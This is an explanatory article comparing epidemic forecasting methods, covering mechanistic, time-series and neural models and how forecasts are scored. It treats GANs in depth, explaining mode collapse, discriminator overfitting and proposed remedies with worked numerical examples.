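# Forecasting epidemics with GANs and other machine-learning models, compared with statistical methods

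## How epidemics are forecast and how forecasts are scored

Epidemic forecasting estimates how many people will fall ill, enter hospital or die of an infectious disease in the coming weeks, given the counts reported so far. Forecasters have long used mechanistic models, which represent transmission from person to person, and statistical models, which extrapolate from past counts. Machine learning has added neural networks, including the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two networks, a generator that makes samples (here, possible courses of an epidemic) and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real data. Whether the newer models forecast better than the older ones depends a good deal on the data they are given, the simple forecast they are compared with and how the forecasts are scored.

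The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a yearly influenza forecasting challenge called FluSight. Under the rules in CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026*, teams submitted forecasts by 11 p.m. each Wednesday from mid-October to late May. They forecast how many patients hospitals would admit with laboratory-confirmed influenza in the current week and each of the next three, for the whole country, each state, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. They could also forecast the week admissions would peak and how high the peak would be. CDC counted roughly 30 participating teams each week. It hopes such forecasts will help health services place staff, beds and antiviral drugs ahead of a surge.

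Forecast ranges can be very wide, even less than three weeks ahead. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) put the likely number of US flu hospital admissions in the week ending February 28 at 4,100 to 24,000, an almost sixfold range.

### What the counts measure

Nobody counts every infection, so forecasters work with a proxy. Brooks (2020) explains in *Pancasting*, a doctoral thesis on forecasting from provisional data, that many people with influenza have no symptoms or never see a doctor, and that doctors do not test every patient they see.

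For decades the usual proxy for influenza in the United States was influenza-like illness (ILI), defined as a visit to a doctor for a fever of at least 37.8 °C with a cough or sore throat and no known cause other than influenza. A network of volunteer clinics and practices, ILINet, reports each week what share of all visits meets that definition. CDC weights the figures by state population and publishes them on the Friday of the following week. Other viruses cause the same symptoms, so the share never drops close to zero in summer. The share also changes with the total number of visits. Around Christmas people put off visits for minor complaints, so the ILI share jumps, often producing a peak in the last week of the year. A model trained on ILI therefore has to fit changes in how people use doctors as well as the spread of a virus.

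The COVID-19 pandemic distorted this measure by changing who went to the doctor and adding another common cause of fever and cough. In the 2021–22 season, FluSight switched to forecasting hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) describes the new data as the first of their kind to cover all 50 states systematically. Reporting became mandatory only in February 2022, so teams had few past seasons to learn from.

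Studies of COVID-19 and many other diseases often use confirmed case counts. These counts change with testing as well as with infection, and Brooks lists changes in tests, case definitions and reporting rules among the shocks that cause problems for ordinary time-series methods. Forecasting cases was difficult during the pandemic, and *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* marks a date on which public communication of case forecasts paused.

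The first figure published for a week is also rarely final. Laboratories take time, some hospitals report a patient only after discharge, and officials later remove errors. Brooks examined an older hospital network, FluSurv-NET, and found that its first figures were nearly always too low, and half the time were about half the final value or less. A forecaster who doesn't correct for this may see a decline while the epidemic is still growing. The first figures for ILI tend to be too low at the start of the season and too high towards the end, so forecasts can predict too late a peak early in the season and too long an epidemic later. Revisions to the newer admissions data were smaller. Mathis and colleagues found that 94% of updates to state-level counts in 2021–22 changed them by fewer than ten admissions, as did 83% in 2022–23. Some teams first forecast the revisions, a step known as backcasting,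 and then forecast the future.

### Mechanistic models, time-series models and neural networks

The simplest mechanistic model is SIR. It divides the population into a susceptible fraction s, an infectious fraction i and a recovered fraction r, and describes the flow between them:

ds/dt = −βsi,  di/dt = βsi − γi,  dr/dt = γi

Here β is the rate at which an infectious person would infect others if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the rate of recovery, so an infection lasts 1/γ on average. Infections grow while βs is larger than γ and shrink once it is smaller. If people stay infectious for four days (γ = 0.25 per day) and β is 0.5 per day, an early case infects β/γ = 2 others, and the epidemic peaks when half the population is still susceptible. The equations produce this downturn even if the data contain no earlier one.

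A team makes a forecast by searching for values of β, γ and the starting fractions that reproduce the counts so far, then running the equations forward. The team also needs an equation that connects infections with data, such as y = Nρi, where N is the population and ρ is the share of infections that the surveillance system detects. If immunity wanes, another term moves people from r back to s. Many different parameter values fit the early weeks of a season about equally well, so teams keep many sets of values and run the equations with each to get a range of possible futures.

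Brooks considers simple models of this type too rigid to follow a full season of surveillance data closely, and prone to overconfident forecasts. Some modellers make them more flexible by adding random variation in transmission or extra noise in the observations. Others simulate individual people, which adds realism but makes the model much harder to fit. Predictive Science, a company that enters a mechanistic model in FluSight, uses a statistical model instead for states with few admissions or when it considers the coming trend very uncertain.

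A time-series model ignores transmission and predicts a series from its own past. In an autoregression of order p, this week's value is a weighted sum of the last p values plus random noise ε:

yₜ = c + φ₁yₜ₋₁ + φ₂yₜ₋₂ + … + φₚyₜ₋ₚ + εₜ

The forecaster estimates the constant c and the weights φ from past data. To forecast further ahead, the forecaster feeds each prediction back into the model as if it were an observation.

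ARIMA extends this in two ways. It can work on the changes from week to week rather than on the levels ("integrated", the I in the name), and it can include recent forecast errors among its inputs ("moving average", the MA). With z for the series after d rounds of differencing, an ARIMA(p, d, q) model is

zₜ = c + φ₁zₜ₋₁ + … + φₚzₜ₋ₚ + εₜ + θ₁εₜ₋₁ + …

with q of the θ terms. Seasonal versions add values from the same time last year.

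If admissions rose from 160 to 200 last week, a model with a single weight of 0.5 on the last change and no constant predicts rises of 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 over the next four weeks, giving forecasts of 220, 230, 235 and 237.5. The curve flattens but never turns down. More elaborate versions can predict a change of direction, but only in ways that a fixed linear rule allows, and standard versions assume normally distributed noise. Brooks regards both restrictions as awkward for sharp, irregular bursts of disease. One remedy is to keep the autoregression but fit a separate equation to each quantile of the outcome.

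A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and the results become the next layer's inputs. During training, a computer feeds in past examples, say ten weeks of counts, compares the output with the week that followed, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A recurrent network processes a series one week at a time and carries forward a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the weeks so far. In its basic form the new state is hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b), where xₜ is the latest input, hₜ₋₁ is the previous state, and W, U and b are weights. Such networks have trouble learning how distant weeks are related, because the training signal tends to fade as it passes back through many steps. The long short-term memory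 network (LSTM) adds a separate memory cell, with gates that control how much old content to keep, how much new information to add and how much to pass on to the output.

This flexibility makes neural networks attractive, but it is also their main risk. Even a small LSTM, with one input series and 32 hidden units, has more than 4,000 weights, while an autoregression on the last three weeks has four coefficients. The LSTM's structure doesn't build in the fact that an epidemic runs out of susceptible people, so the network has to learn this and every other such regularity from examples.

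The boundaries between these families are imprecise in practice. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* sorted models by keywords in the teams' descriptions. It counted "neural", "lstm" and "random forest" as machine-learning keywords, but also "Bayesian", which describes many statistical and mechanistic models. It labeled a model statistical if the description matched neither the machine-learning nor the mechanistic keywords, and a model could have several labels. Comparisons of whole families therefore deserve some caution.

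### Distributions, baselines and ensembles

A range like 4,100 to 24,000 comes from a probabilistic forecast, which gives a distribution over outcomes. FluSight collects this distribution as 23 quantiles, from 0.01 to 0.99. The outcome should be at or below the 0.9 quantile, for example, nine times in ten. Pairs of quantiles form central intervals, such as the middle 50% of the distribution between the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles. In earlier seasons, FluSight used a histogram, with a probability for each of many narrow bins of ILI. A histogram works if the organisers can guess the range of outcomes beforehand, which they could not do for COVID-19.

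Quantiles for separate weeks are not enough to calculate the probability that admissions will exceed 20,000 in at least one of the next four weeks, because that also depends on how admissions in one week relate to those in the others. This probability can be estimated from sampled trajectories, each of which is a possible course of the epidemic across all the weeks. In 2025–26, CDC accepted 100 such trajectories per forecast alongside the quantiles.

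Each of these forecasts needs a baseline, a simple reference that a useful model must beat. The FluSight baseline uses last week's count as its median for each of the next four weeks. The spread around that median comes from past week-to-week changes in the same state, with each change counted as both a rise and a fall, and negative counts are cut off. Its median never predicts a rise or a fall, yet only six models beat it in 2021–22. Influenza researchers also use a seasonal baseline, built from previous years alone. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* (Reich, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) compared 21 models with a baseline of this kind. A seasonal baseline is weak in an unusual year, while last week's count is hard to beat one week ahead when little is changing. A study that compares a neural network only with other neural networks does not show that any of them is worth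 using.

Most challenges also combine the submitted models into an ensemble. The FluSight ensemble takes the median of each quantile across models. If three models put their 0.9 quantiles at 150, 180 and 400, the ensemble's is 180, and it would still be 180 if the highest were 200. Reich and colleagues say that combining models helps because the models use different data and methods, and because their errors partly cancel. They also built a weighted average, with weights based on the models' accuracy in seven earlier seasons. An ensemble can fail when its models make the same errors, and CDC warns that its own ensemble may miss rapid changes.

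### Coverage and the weighted interval score

The simplest check on a probabilistic forecast is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. Over many forecasts, 50% intervals should contain about half the outcomes and 95% intervals about 95%. Lower coverage means the forecaster was overconfident. In 2021–22, the FluSight ensemble's 95% intervals contained 89% of outcomes one week ahead and 83% four weeks ahead. But forecasters can get high coverage just by making their intervals very wide, since an interval from zero to a state's population will always contain the outcome.

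A good score has to reward narrow intervals and punish misses together. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out the one that most epidemic challenges now use. It starts from the interval score. For a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, and an observed value y, the score is

IS(α) = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0)

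The first term is the width of the interval. The other terms apply only when the outcome falls below or above the interval, and they grow with the size of the miss. Their factor 2/α makes the penalty larger for intervals that are meant to contain the outcome more often. The penalty is 4 for each unit outside a 50% interval and 20 for each unit outside a 90% interval.

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K such intervals with the distance of the outcome from the median m:

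WIS = 1/(K + ½) × [½ × |y − m| + Σₖ (αₖ/2) × IS(αₖ)]

Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecast of hospital admissions has a median of 100, a 50% interval of 80 to 130 and a 90% interval of 50 to 200, and hospitals then report 160 admissions.

- The median is off by 60.
- The 50% interval is 50 wide and misses by 30, so its score is 50 + 4 × 30 = 170.
- The 90% interval contains the outcome, so its score is its width, 150.

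With K = 2, the WIS is 0.4 × (0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 170 + 0.05 × 150) = 32. Of those 32 points, 8 come from the width of the intervals and 24 from forecasting too low. Bracher and colleagues recommend this split because it can show whether a model's poor score comes from wide intervals or from forecasts that are consistently too high or too low.

A more confident forecast might have the same median but a 50% interval of 95 to 105 and a 90% interval of 85 to 115. Its WIS for the outcome of 160 is 53.6. If the outcome had been exactly 100, its WIS would have been 1.6, compared with 8 for the wider forecast. Justified confidence improves the score, and over many weeks forecasters get the best scores by reporting the distribution they believe in. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

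WIS approximates an older measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

F is the forecast's cumulative distribution, and the indicator 1{x ≥ y} jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed value, so the score measures the distance between the forecast curve and a perfect step. WIS closely approximates this score when it uses many evenly spaced intervals, and both reduce to the absolute error if the forecast is a single number. Both are in the units of the data, so the 32 above means 32 admissions. The same median issued as a point forecast would have scored 60.

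FluSight formerly used a variant of the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. The variant also credited probability on nearby values. The logarithmic score and WIS can rank forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare a wide forecast with a mean of 60 and a narrower one with a mean of 80, when the outcome is 190. The wide forecast gets a slightly better logarithmic score because its tail gives 190 more probability. The narrower forecast gets a better WIS because it is nearer the outcome, scoring 88.9 against 105.3, where lower is better (corrected values from Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Correction*). If these were forecasts of the hospital beds needed, a manager who followed the narrower one would have been less badly prepared.

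WIS penalizes a forecast less severely than the logarithmic score does when an outcome that was given no probability occurs. The logarithmic score is then minus infinity (FluSight cut it off at −10), while the WIS penalty grows only in proportion to the distance between the forecast and the outcome. This matters for GANs because they typically fail by omitting possible outcomes.

WIS is in the units of the data, so large states and busy weeks dominate its average. Bracher and colleagues defend this, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. By the 2023–24 season, CDC was instead scoring the logarithms of the counts, which makes those two errors similar in size. A national planner might prefer scores based on the raw counts, while a health officer in a small state might prefer the logarithms, and a model's rank can depend on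 which is used.

Relative WIS is a model's score divided by the baseline's, so a value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline. If the baseline had scored 40 in the worked example, the relative WIS would be 32/40 = 0.8. For 2023–24, CDC used geometric means and compared each model with the baseline only on the forecasts the model had submitted. Without this matching, a team could improve its average by skipping hard weeks. One entry in 2022–23 had a lower average WIS than the baseline (61.14 against 67.69) but a relative WIS of 1.05, probably because it had submitted only about three quarters of the requested forecasts.

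Scores from different periods are not on the same scale. In *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) used a form of the logarithmic score for the ILI seasons and relative WIS on log counts for the admissions seasons. These scores can be used to rank models within each period, but not to tell whether forecasts in general became more accurate after the change from ILI to admissions.

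### Retrospective and real-time tests

In a retrospective test, researchers give a model only the earlier data from a past epidemic and have it forecast the rest. In a real-time test, they submit forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Most published comparisons are retrospective, and these can overstate a model's performance in at least two ways.

Brooks points out that a fair retrospective test must use the data as they stood on the day of each forecast. Many studies use the final series instead, which includes corrected counts for the weeks just before each forecast that no forecaster had at the time. A model that relies heavily on the last few data points may benefit most from these corrections.

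The other is that researchers choose inputs, settings and sometimes the model itself after seeing which choices work on the test epidemic. Reich and colleagues guarded against this by listing five candidate ensembles in advance, choosing the one that performed best on seven past seasons and committing to it before the 2017/18 season began. It scored 0.406 on the past seasons and 0.337 in real time, on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects the average probability given to values near the outcome. Part of that drop must come from the season, which was one of the most severe in 15 years, but the ensemble still beat each of its component models.

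The gap can be much larger for a single model. The finished network in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lemaitre and Lessler, 2026) ranked 5th of 33 for 2023–24 when run on corrected data. An earlier version ranked 24th of 27 on the forecasts that Lemaitre and Lessler submitted during that season.

Real-time tests cover only one influenza season a year, under that year's particular virus and weather. A researcher who wants to compare fifty versions of a network therefore has to test them on data from past seasons.

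## How a GAN produces a forecast and why it can miss possible outcomes

A neural network trained to minimize the squared error of a single-number forecast learns to predict an average of the possible outcomes, which may never occur itself. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Sensory Data With Generative Adversarial Networks* (Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a series that goes to 1 in 80% of cases and to 0 in the other 20%, after histories that look the same. The network minimizes its squared error by forecasting 0.8 every time. Koochali and colleagues instead proposed ForGAN, a GAN that generates possible next values. They knew of no earlier use of a GAN for forecasting.

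### Two networks with one objective

A GAN learns to imitate a distribution from examples, without a formula for it. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z, usually drawn from a normal distribution, into a sample G(z). The discriminator D outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that a sample is real. In the original version, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, both networks train on the same quantity V:

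min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real samples x and the second is over the noise. The discriminator learns to raise V by scoring real samples near 1 and generated ones near 0, while the generator learns to lower V by producing samples that the discriminator scores as real.

For any given generator, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_model(x))

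where p_data(x) and p_model(x) are the probabilities of x in the real and the generated data. If the two distributions match, D* is ½ everywhere and V is 2 log ½, or about −1.39. Any mismatch makes V higher than that, and a missing outcome is a mismatch. So the objective does penalize omissions, provided that the discriminator is always at its best.

In practice it never is, because finding the best discriminator again after every small change to the generator would take far too long. The computer alternates small steps instead. Llorens-Terrazas and Meitz (2026), in *Generative Predictive Distributions for Time Series*, give a typical loop for a forecasting GAN:

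1. Take a batch of real examples, draw noise and generate a fake to go with each.
2. Score the real and the fake examples, and shift the discriminator's weights slightly to move the two sets of scores apart.
3. Draw new noise and generate again. Hold the discriminator fixed, and shift the generator's weights slightly to raise the scores of the fakes.
4. Go on to the next batch.

ForGAN takes several discriminator steps for each generator step. Neither network's loss helps much in deciding when to stop training, because each depends on how good the other network currently is. Llorens-Terrazas and Meitz therefore monitor a separate measure of the distance between real and generated samples. Training is also not guaranteed to converge, because a step that improves one network can undo the other's progress. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) called this the largest problem facing GANs,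 and Llorens-Terrazas and Meitz still leave the convergence of their algorithm to future research.

### Adding the history

A GAN trained this way on past influenza seasons would generate seasons at random, so it couldn't forecast the current one. A conditional GAN gives both networks the recent history h as an extra input. The generator becomes G(z, h), and the discriminator D(x, h) estimates whether x is a real continuation of h.

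A forecaster gives the generator the latest weeks of data and runs it many times, with new noise each time. Each run produces one possible future. After 100 runs, the 90th-lowest value is roughly the 0.9 quantile, and the forecaster can find the other quantiles the same way. If each run covers several weeks, the runs are sampled trajectories of the kind that FluSight accepts.

An ordinary autoregression also fits this description. With one lag it is G(z, yₜ₋₁) = c + φyₜ₋₁ + σz, where the previous value sets the centre of the forecast and the noise spreads it out in a bell curve of constant width. Llorens-Terrazas and Meitz prove that a suitable function G exists for any predictive distribution, however irregular, as long as the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. Training may not find that function, however. A forecast of either 200 or 800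 admissions needs a function that returns 200 when z is negative and 800 when it is positive. A neural network can approximate this with a very steep slope around zero, but because its output changes continuously with z, a few samples will land between the two values.

ForGAN is a fairly simple example of the design. Its generator passes the history through a recurrent layer, appends the noise to that layer's output, and passes the result through two more layers to produce a single value for the next time step. The discriminator appends a real or generated value to the same history, passes the extended series through its own recurrent layer, and outputs one score.

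Koochali and colleagues tested ForGAN mainly on simulated data from the Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection whose solutions are chaotic. They made 100,000 noisy series in five clusters, with nearly identical histories within each cluster. They picked the value to forecast at random from one of three later times, so every history had several possible continuations. For comparison, they trained the generator network alone to minimise squared error. That version had the lower squared error, as expected, but its forecasts gathered around each cluster's average and did not resemble the actual outcomes. ForGAN reproduced the separate peaks in the distribution of outcomes. It also did better on a standard chaotic benchmark series. On real internet traffic, ForGAN had a slightly larger percentage error, but its forecasts as a set matched the distribution of the data nearly twice as well.

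The Lorenz test shows that a conditional GAN can represent several distinct futures, but the networks had training data of a kind that no epidemic provides. They trained on half of the 100,000 series, which included thousands of near-copies of each history that together covered every possible continuation.

ForGAN also forecasts only one step ahead. To go further, a forecaster has to feed its output back in, as with an autoregression, and errors then build up. Wang, Zeng and Li (2023), in *AEC-GAN*, trained two earlier time-series GANs on a simple sine wave and ran each for 1,000 steps. One produced waves with an unstable frequency, and the other produced waves that shrank. AEC-GAN adds a third network that corrects the recent generated values before the generator reuses them. On a dataset of influenza-like illness, it produced synthetic series with more realistic extremes than four other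 GANs, though one of them did better on skewness and another on the correlation between successive weeks. Koochali's doctoral thesis, *Decision-Making in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024), later extended ForGAN to several steps and reports high accuracy in a comparison with 11 other models on 12 datasets.

### How outcomes go missing

Suppose flu admissions dip in midseason. A few weeks later, they will be either 200 a week, because the season is ending, or 800 a week, because a second wave has begun. The two outcomes are equally likely, and we assume for now that the training data contain many dips followed by each.

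Early in training, the discriminator's scores are rough. Suppose it gives 800 a score of 0.6 and 200 a score of 0.5. These scores are fixed during the generator's step, and the generator's loss averages over samples that are scored separately. Moving any sample from 200 to 800 lowers the loss, so the loss is lowest when every sample is at 800. The loss includes no penalty for producing identical samples or for producing none near 200.

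The discriminator then takes its step. Half of the real outcomes and all of the generated ones are at 800, so the best score there is now 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. At 200 the best score is 1, because only real data occur there. With this discriminator, V is about −0.95, compared with −1.39 for a correct generator, so the objective now reflects the omission. But the generator's next step follows the discriminator's slope at the latest generated samples, which are all at 800. The slope there may be close to zero or may point away from 200. If it leads to 200, all the samples are likely to move there together, leaving none at 800.

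This failure is called mode collapse, where a mode is a peak in the distribution of outcomes. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* gives an example of a GAN that is learning a distribution with several peaks and cycles from one to the next as the discriminator learns to reject each in turn. Goodfellow attributes this to the order of optimization. Finding the generator that does best against the best discriminator gives the right distribution, but finding the best generator for a fixed discriminator gives only the single point with the highest score. Training alternates small steps on the two networks, which should approximate the first procedure but often behaves like the second. Goodfellow adds that total collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, and that no particular loss function seems to be responsible, since GANs with other losses also collapse.

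### One observed future for each history

Real surveillance data are less helpful than the data in the example, because an exact sequence of weekly counts occurs only once and is followed by one outcome. Llorens-Terrazas and Meitz make the general point that the data show how histories and outcomes occur together, but not the distribution of outcomes for a given history. A network can learn about that distribution only from other histories that it treats as similar.

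Suppose the record contains only one dip of this kind, followed by 800. A generator that returns 800 regardless of the noise reproduces the record perfectly. A generator that returns 200 half the time forecasts better, but the data contain no example of this dip followed by 200, and a discriminator with enough weights can learn to score that combination as fake. The correct forecast then has a worse training loss than the collapsed one, so even perfect optimisation would not fix the problem.

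Researchers first met this problem when generating images. A conditional GAN that turns a label or a sketch into a picture usually has one true picture for each input, and according to *Diverse Image Synthesis from Semantic Layouts via Conditional IMLE* (2018) its output therefore collapses to a single mode around that picture. *Mode Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Image Synthesis* (2019) gives a second reason, that generators tend to ignore the noise because the input is so much larger and more informative. *Multi-View Data Generation Without View Supervision* (2017), summarizing earlier studies, reports that the resulting network behaves almost deterministically. The first reason applies fully to epidemics, but the second should matter less because the input may be just ten weekly counts.

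A GAN that produces only one forecast for each history can still appear to work well, because its forecasts differ between histories and may range as widely across a whole test set as the real outcomes do. Koochali and colleagues calculated their main measure of distributional fit on forecasts pooled over the test set, so that measure alone could not reveal this failure. They provide better evidence in a plot of 100 samples for each of two randomly selected histories, where the samples do spread over the possible outcomes.

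### What a missing outcome costs

The CRPS, the score that WIS approximates, can put a price on collapse. For a forecast in the form of samples, an equivalent formula is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast and y is the outcome. The first term is the average distance between forecast and outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. Here are the scores of five forecasts for the admissions after the dip.

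| Forecast | If 200 occurs | If 800 occurs | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 800 (collapsed) | 600 | 0 | 300 |
| Always 500 (the average) | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Any value from 200 to 800, equally likely | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Normal curve, mean 500, standard deviation 300 | 181 | 181 | 181 |
| 200 or 800, equally likely (correct) | 150 | 150 | 150 |

Draws from the correct forecast are on average 300 from the outcome and 300 from each other, so its score is 300 − 150 = 150. Draws from the uniform spread are also on average 300 from the outcome but only 200 from each other, so its score is 300 − 100 = 200.

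A wide forecast therefore scores much better than one that has collapsed onto one of the two outcomes. A simple time-series model would produce the normal curve if it had the right mean and variance but did not represent the two outcomes separately. Compared with that model, a GAN can gain at most 31 points by getting both peaks right, and it loses 119 if it misses one.

Partial collapse worsens the score less than full collapse does. If a generator puts a share p of its samples at 800 and the rest at 200, its expected score is 300 × (p² + (1 − p)²), which is 246 at p = 0.9. The generator scores better than the uniform spread only if it puts at least 21% of its samples at the less frequent outcome.

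The table also shows that a short test can easily mislead. The outcome is 800 in half of all cases, and the collapsed forecast then gets a perfect score. A study with one such dip in its test period therefore has an even chance of ranking the collapsed forecast first. With two dips, the collapsed forecast still has a one in four chance of scoring perfectly on both.

### When the discriminator memorises its data

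A discriminator is supposed to learn what real epidemics have in common, but with few examples it can instead learn to recognise those examples. This overfitting can be detected by holding back some real data during training. A discriminator that has overfitted scores the real data it was trained on much higher than the data held back. *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (2023) gives the gap between the two average scores as the usual definition of overfitting in GANs.

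Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, traced the process by training the same image GAN on progressively smaller subsets of large image collections. Every run began in much the same way, with the discriminator's scores for real and generated images overlapping. The scores then drifted apart as the discriminator became more confident, and the generated images began to get worse at about the point where the overlap became too small. The discriminator's accuracy on held-out real images also fell. All of this happened earlier when there was less data.

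When a discriminator memorises a small set of epidemic curves, it scores a plausible curve that has not happened yet as fake. The generator can then get high scores only by staying close to the recorded curves, so besides producing poor samples, it can miss plausible outcomes. Having only one observed future to learn from pushes the generator in the same direction.

The usual remedy is augmentation, in which researchers add altered copies of the training examples. Karras and colleagues used it to keep the discriminator from becoming overconfident. Even for images, though, it has limits. *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021) found that a discriminator with a recent form of augmentation still overfitted a set of 1,000 faces, and *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) found that augmentation did not stop the generator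 from reproducing training samples. Epidemic curves also offer fewer safe alterations. Flipping a picture of a face still gives a realistic face, but reversing or stretching an epidemic curve changes how fast cases grow, which is what the model needs to learn. Wang and colleagues instead perturb the history only slightly, in whichever direction most misleads the discriminator, and train on the perturbed versions too.

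### Remedies

Researchers have proposed many fixes for mode collapse. Cobbinah, Nunoo-Mensah and colleagues, in *Diversity in Stable GANs*, group them into changes to the architecture, changes to the loss, regularisation and combinations of these, and consider the combinations particularly promising. Barsha and Eberle (2025), in *An In-Depth Review and Analysis of Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks*, still identify gaps in existing methods. Two early methods addressed the mechanism directly. In one, the discriminator compared samples within a batch so that it could detect when they were too alike. In the other, each generator update accounted for how the discriminator would respond over its next few steps.

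The best-known GAN with a modified loss is the Wasserstein GAN. Its discriminator outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability, with a limit on how steeply the score can change. The objective is the difference between the average scores of real and generated samples. The maximum of this difference equals the smallest average distance the generated samples would have to move to match the real ones. For the collapsed forecast in the example, half of the samples have to move by 600, so the distance is 300.

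The Wasserstein distance fixes a weakness in the original loss. If the real value is 800 and the generator produces either 300 or 790, a perfect discriminator separates real from fake in both cases. The original loss is therefore the same for both, and gives the generator little indication of which way to move. The Wasserstein distance falls from 500 to 10, so it still provides a direction when the discriminator is very accurate. However, it doesn't solve the problem of having only one observed future. If only 800 followed the dip on record, a generator that always returns 800 has a Wasserstein distance of zero. Xiao, Ni and Yang (2025) point out in *MCGAN* that the conditional version is also difficult to use in practice, because it needs the average score of the real outcomes for each history. When histories are continuous quantities such as case rates, re-estimating this average after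 every discriminator update takes a lot of computation or is impossible.

Llorens-Terrazas and Meitz used a relativistic loss, which depends only on how much higher the discriminator scores a real outcome than a generated one for the same history. They found it more stable than both the Wasserstein loss and the original one, and with it they could train a forecasting GAN in about a minute on a laptop. In one test, they forecast how much a US stock index would fluctuate each day, using 2,000 days for training and 2,096 for testing. On the raw data, the GAN had an error of 0.147 on their preferred measure, against 0.211 for an autoregression with five lags. After they took logarithms, a routine step in statistics, the errors were almost equal, at 0.143 for the GAN and 0.142 for the autoregression. The test scored point forecasts, so it does not show whether the GAN's distributions missed possible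 outcomes. A training set of the same size would take 38 years to collect for a disease observed weekly. Llorens-Terrazas and Meitz also prove that the estimated weights approach the best available ones as a stationary series grows longer, if the algorithm gets close enough to a solution, but they do not prove that the forecast distribution approaches the true one.

MCGAN, the method of Xiao and colleagues, changes only the generator's loss. For each history in the data, the generator produces many samples, and the computer averages their discriminator scores. The loss is the squared difference between that average and the score of the outcome that actually followed:

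L = E[(D(x, h) − average of D(G(z, h), h) over z)²]

Suppose the discriminator scores 800 as 1 and 200 as 0, and the data contain many dips, half followed by 800 and half by 200. If the generator puts a share q of its samples at 800, the average generated score is q and the loss is ½(1 − q)² + ½q². This is ½ for a collapsed generator and falls to its minimum of ¼ at q = ½. The loss therefore favors the right proportions, whereas the ordinary generator step favors only the highest score. The updates also shrink as the average scores of real and generated samples approach each other, even if the discriminator is still far from its best, which damps the oscillations seen in other GANs.

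The method still depends on a discriminator that can distinguish the relevant outcomes. If the score rose in a straight line from 200 to 800, a generator that always returned 500 would also have an average score of ½ and the same minimal loss. Xiao and colleagues rule this out in their proof by assuming that the score is on the correct side of a threshold wherever real outcomes are more or less common than generated ones. If the data contain a single dip, followed by 800, the loss is lowest at q = 1, so the generator collapses again.

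In their experiments, recall, a measure of how much of the real variety a generator covers, rose from 0.40 to 0.45 on pictures of faces and from 0.33 to 0.43 on a collection of varied images, but only from 0.22 to 0.23 on pictures of bedrooms. On stock-market series, errors in the correlations between variables fell by more than a third, but the error in the overall distribution of values rose slightly, from 0.0087 to 0.0100. Of these measures, the fit to the overall distribution is arguably the closest to what a probabilistic forecaster needs.

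MCGAN's loss resembles a much older practice that has the opposite effect. *ForecastGAN* (Fatima and Rahimi, 2025), which still lists mode collapse among the difficulties of forecasting with GANs, describes several earlier forecasters that add each sample's squared or absolute error to the generator's loss. In the example, samples split evenly between 200 and 800 have an average squared error of 180,000, while samples that are all at 500 have one of 90,000. The added term makes training steadier, but it penalizes any spread, including the correct one. MCGAN avoids this by averaging over the samples before comparing them with the outcome. Koochali's thesis instead trains ForGAN on the CRPS, which gives credit for spread.

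Regularisation attacks the neglected noise input directly. A mode-seeking term rewards the generator when two different noise inputs for the same history give different outputs, using the ratio

|G(z₁, h) − G(z₂, h)| / |z₁ − z₂|

A generator that ignores its noise has a ratio of zero, so the term discourages complete collapse even when there is only one observed future per history. But it rewards spread whether or not the future is uncertain, and it contains no information about how likely each outcome is. The modeller has to choose its weight, and too high a weight makes the intervals too wide. *Rethinking conditional GAN training* (2020) also argues that terms of this kind distort how outputs vary with the noise. This distortion matters in forecasting because the forecast probability of an outcome is the share of noise inputs that produce it.

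Judging whether any of these remedies has worked is harder for time series than for pictures. A person can spot the same face recurring, but nobody can reliably recognise collapse in a set of curves by eye, as Abbahaddou and Aboussalah (2024) observe in *Grassmannian Geometry Meets Dynamic Mode Decomposition in DMD-GEN*. A single series also mixes trends, seasons and short fluctuations, so it is unclear what should count as a mode. Abbahaddou and Aboussalah propose extracting the main dynamic patterns from real and generated series and measuring how far apart the two sets are. The 2025 version, *A Geometry-Aware Metric for Mode Collapse in Time Series Generative Models*, describes the problem as still largely unaddressed for time series.

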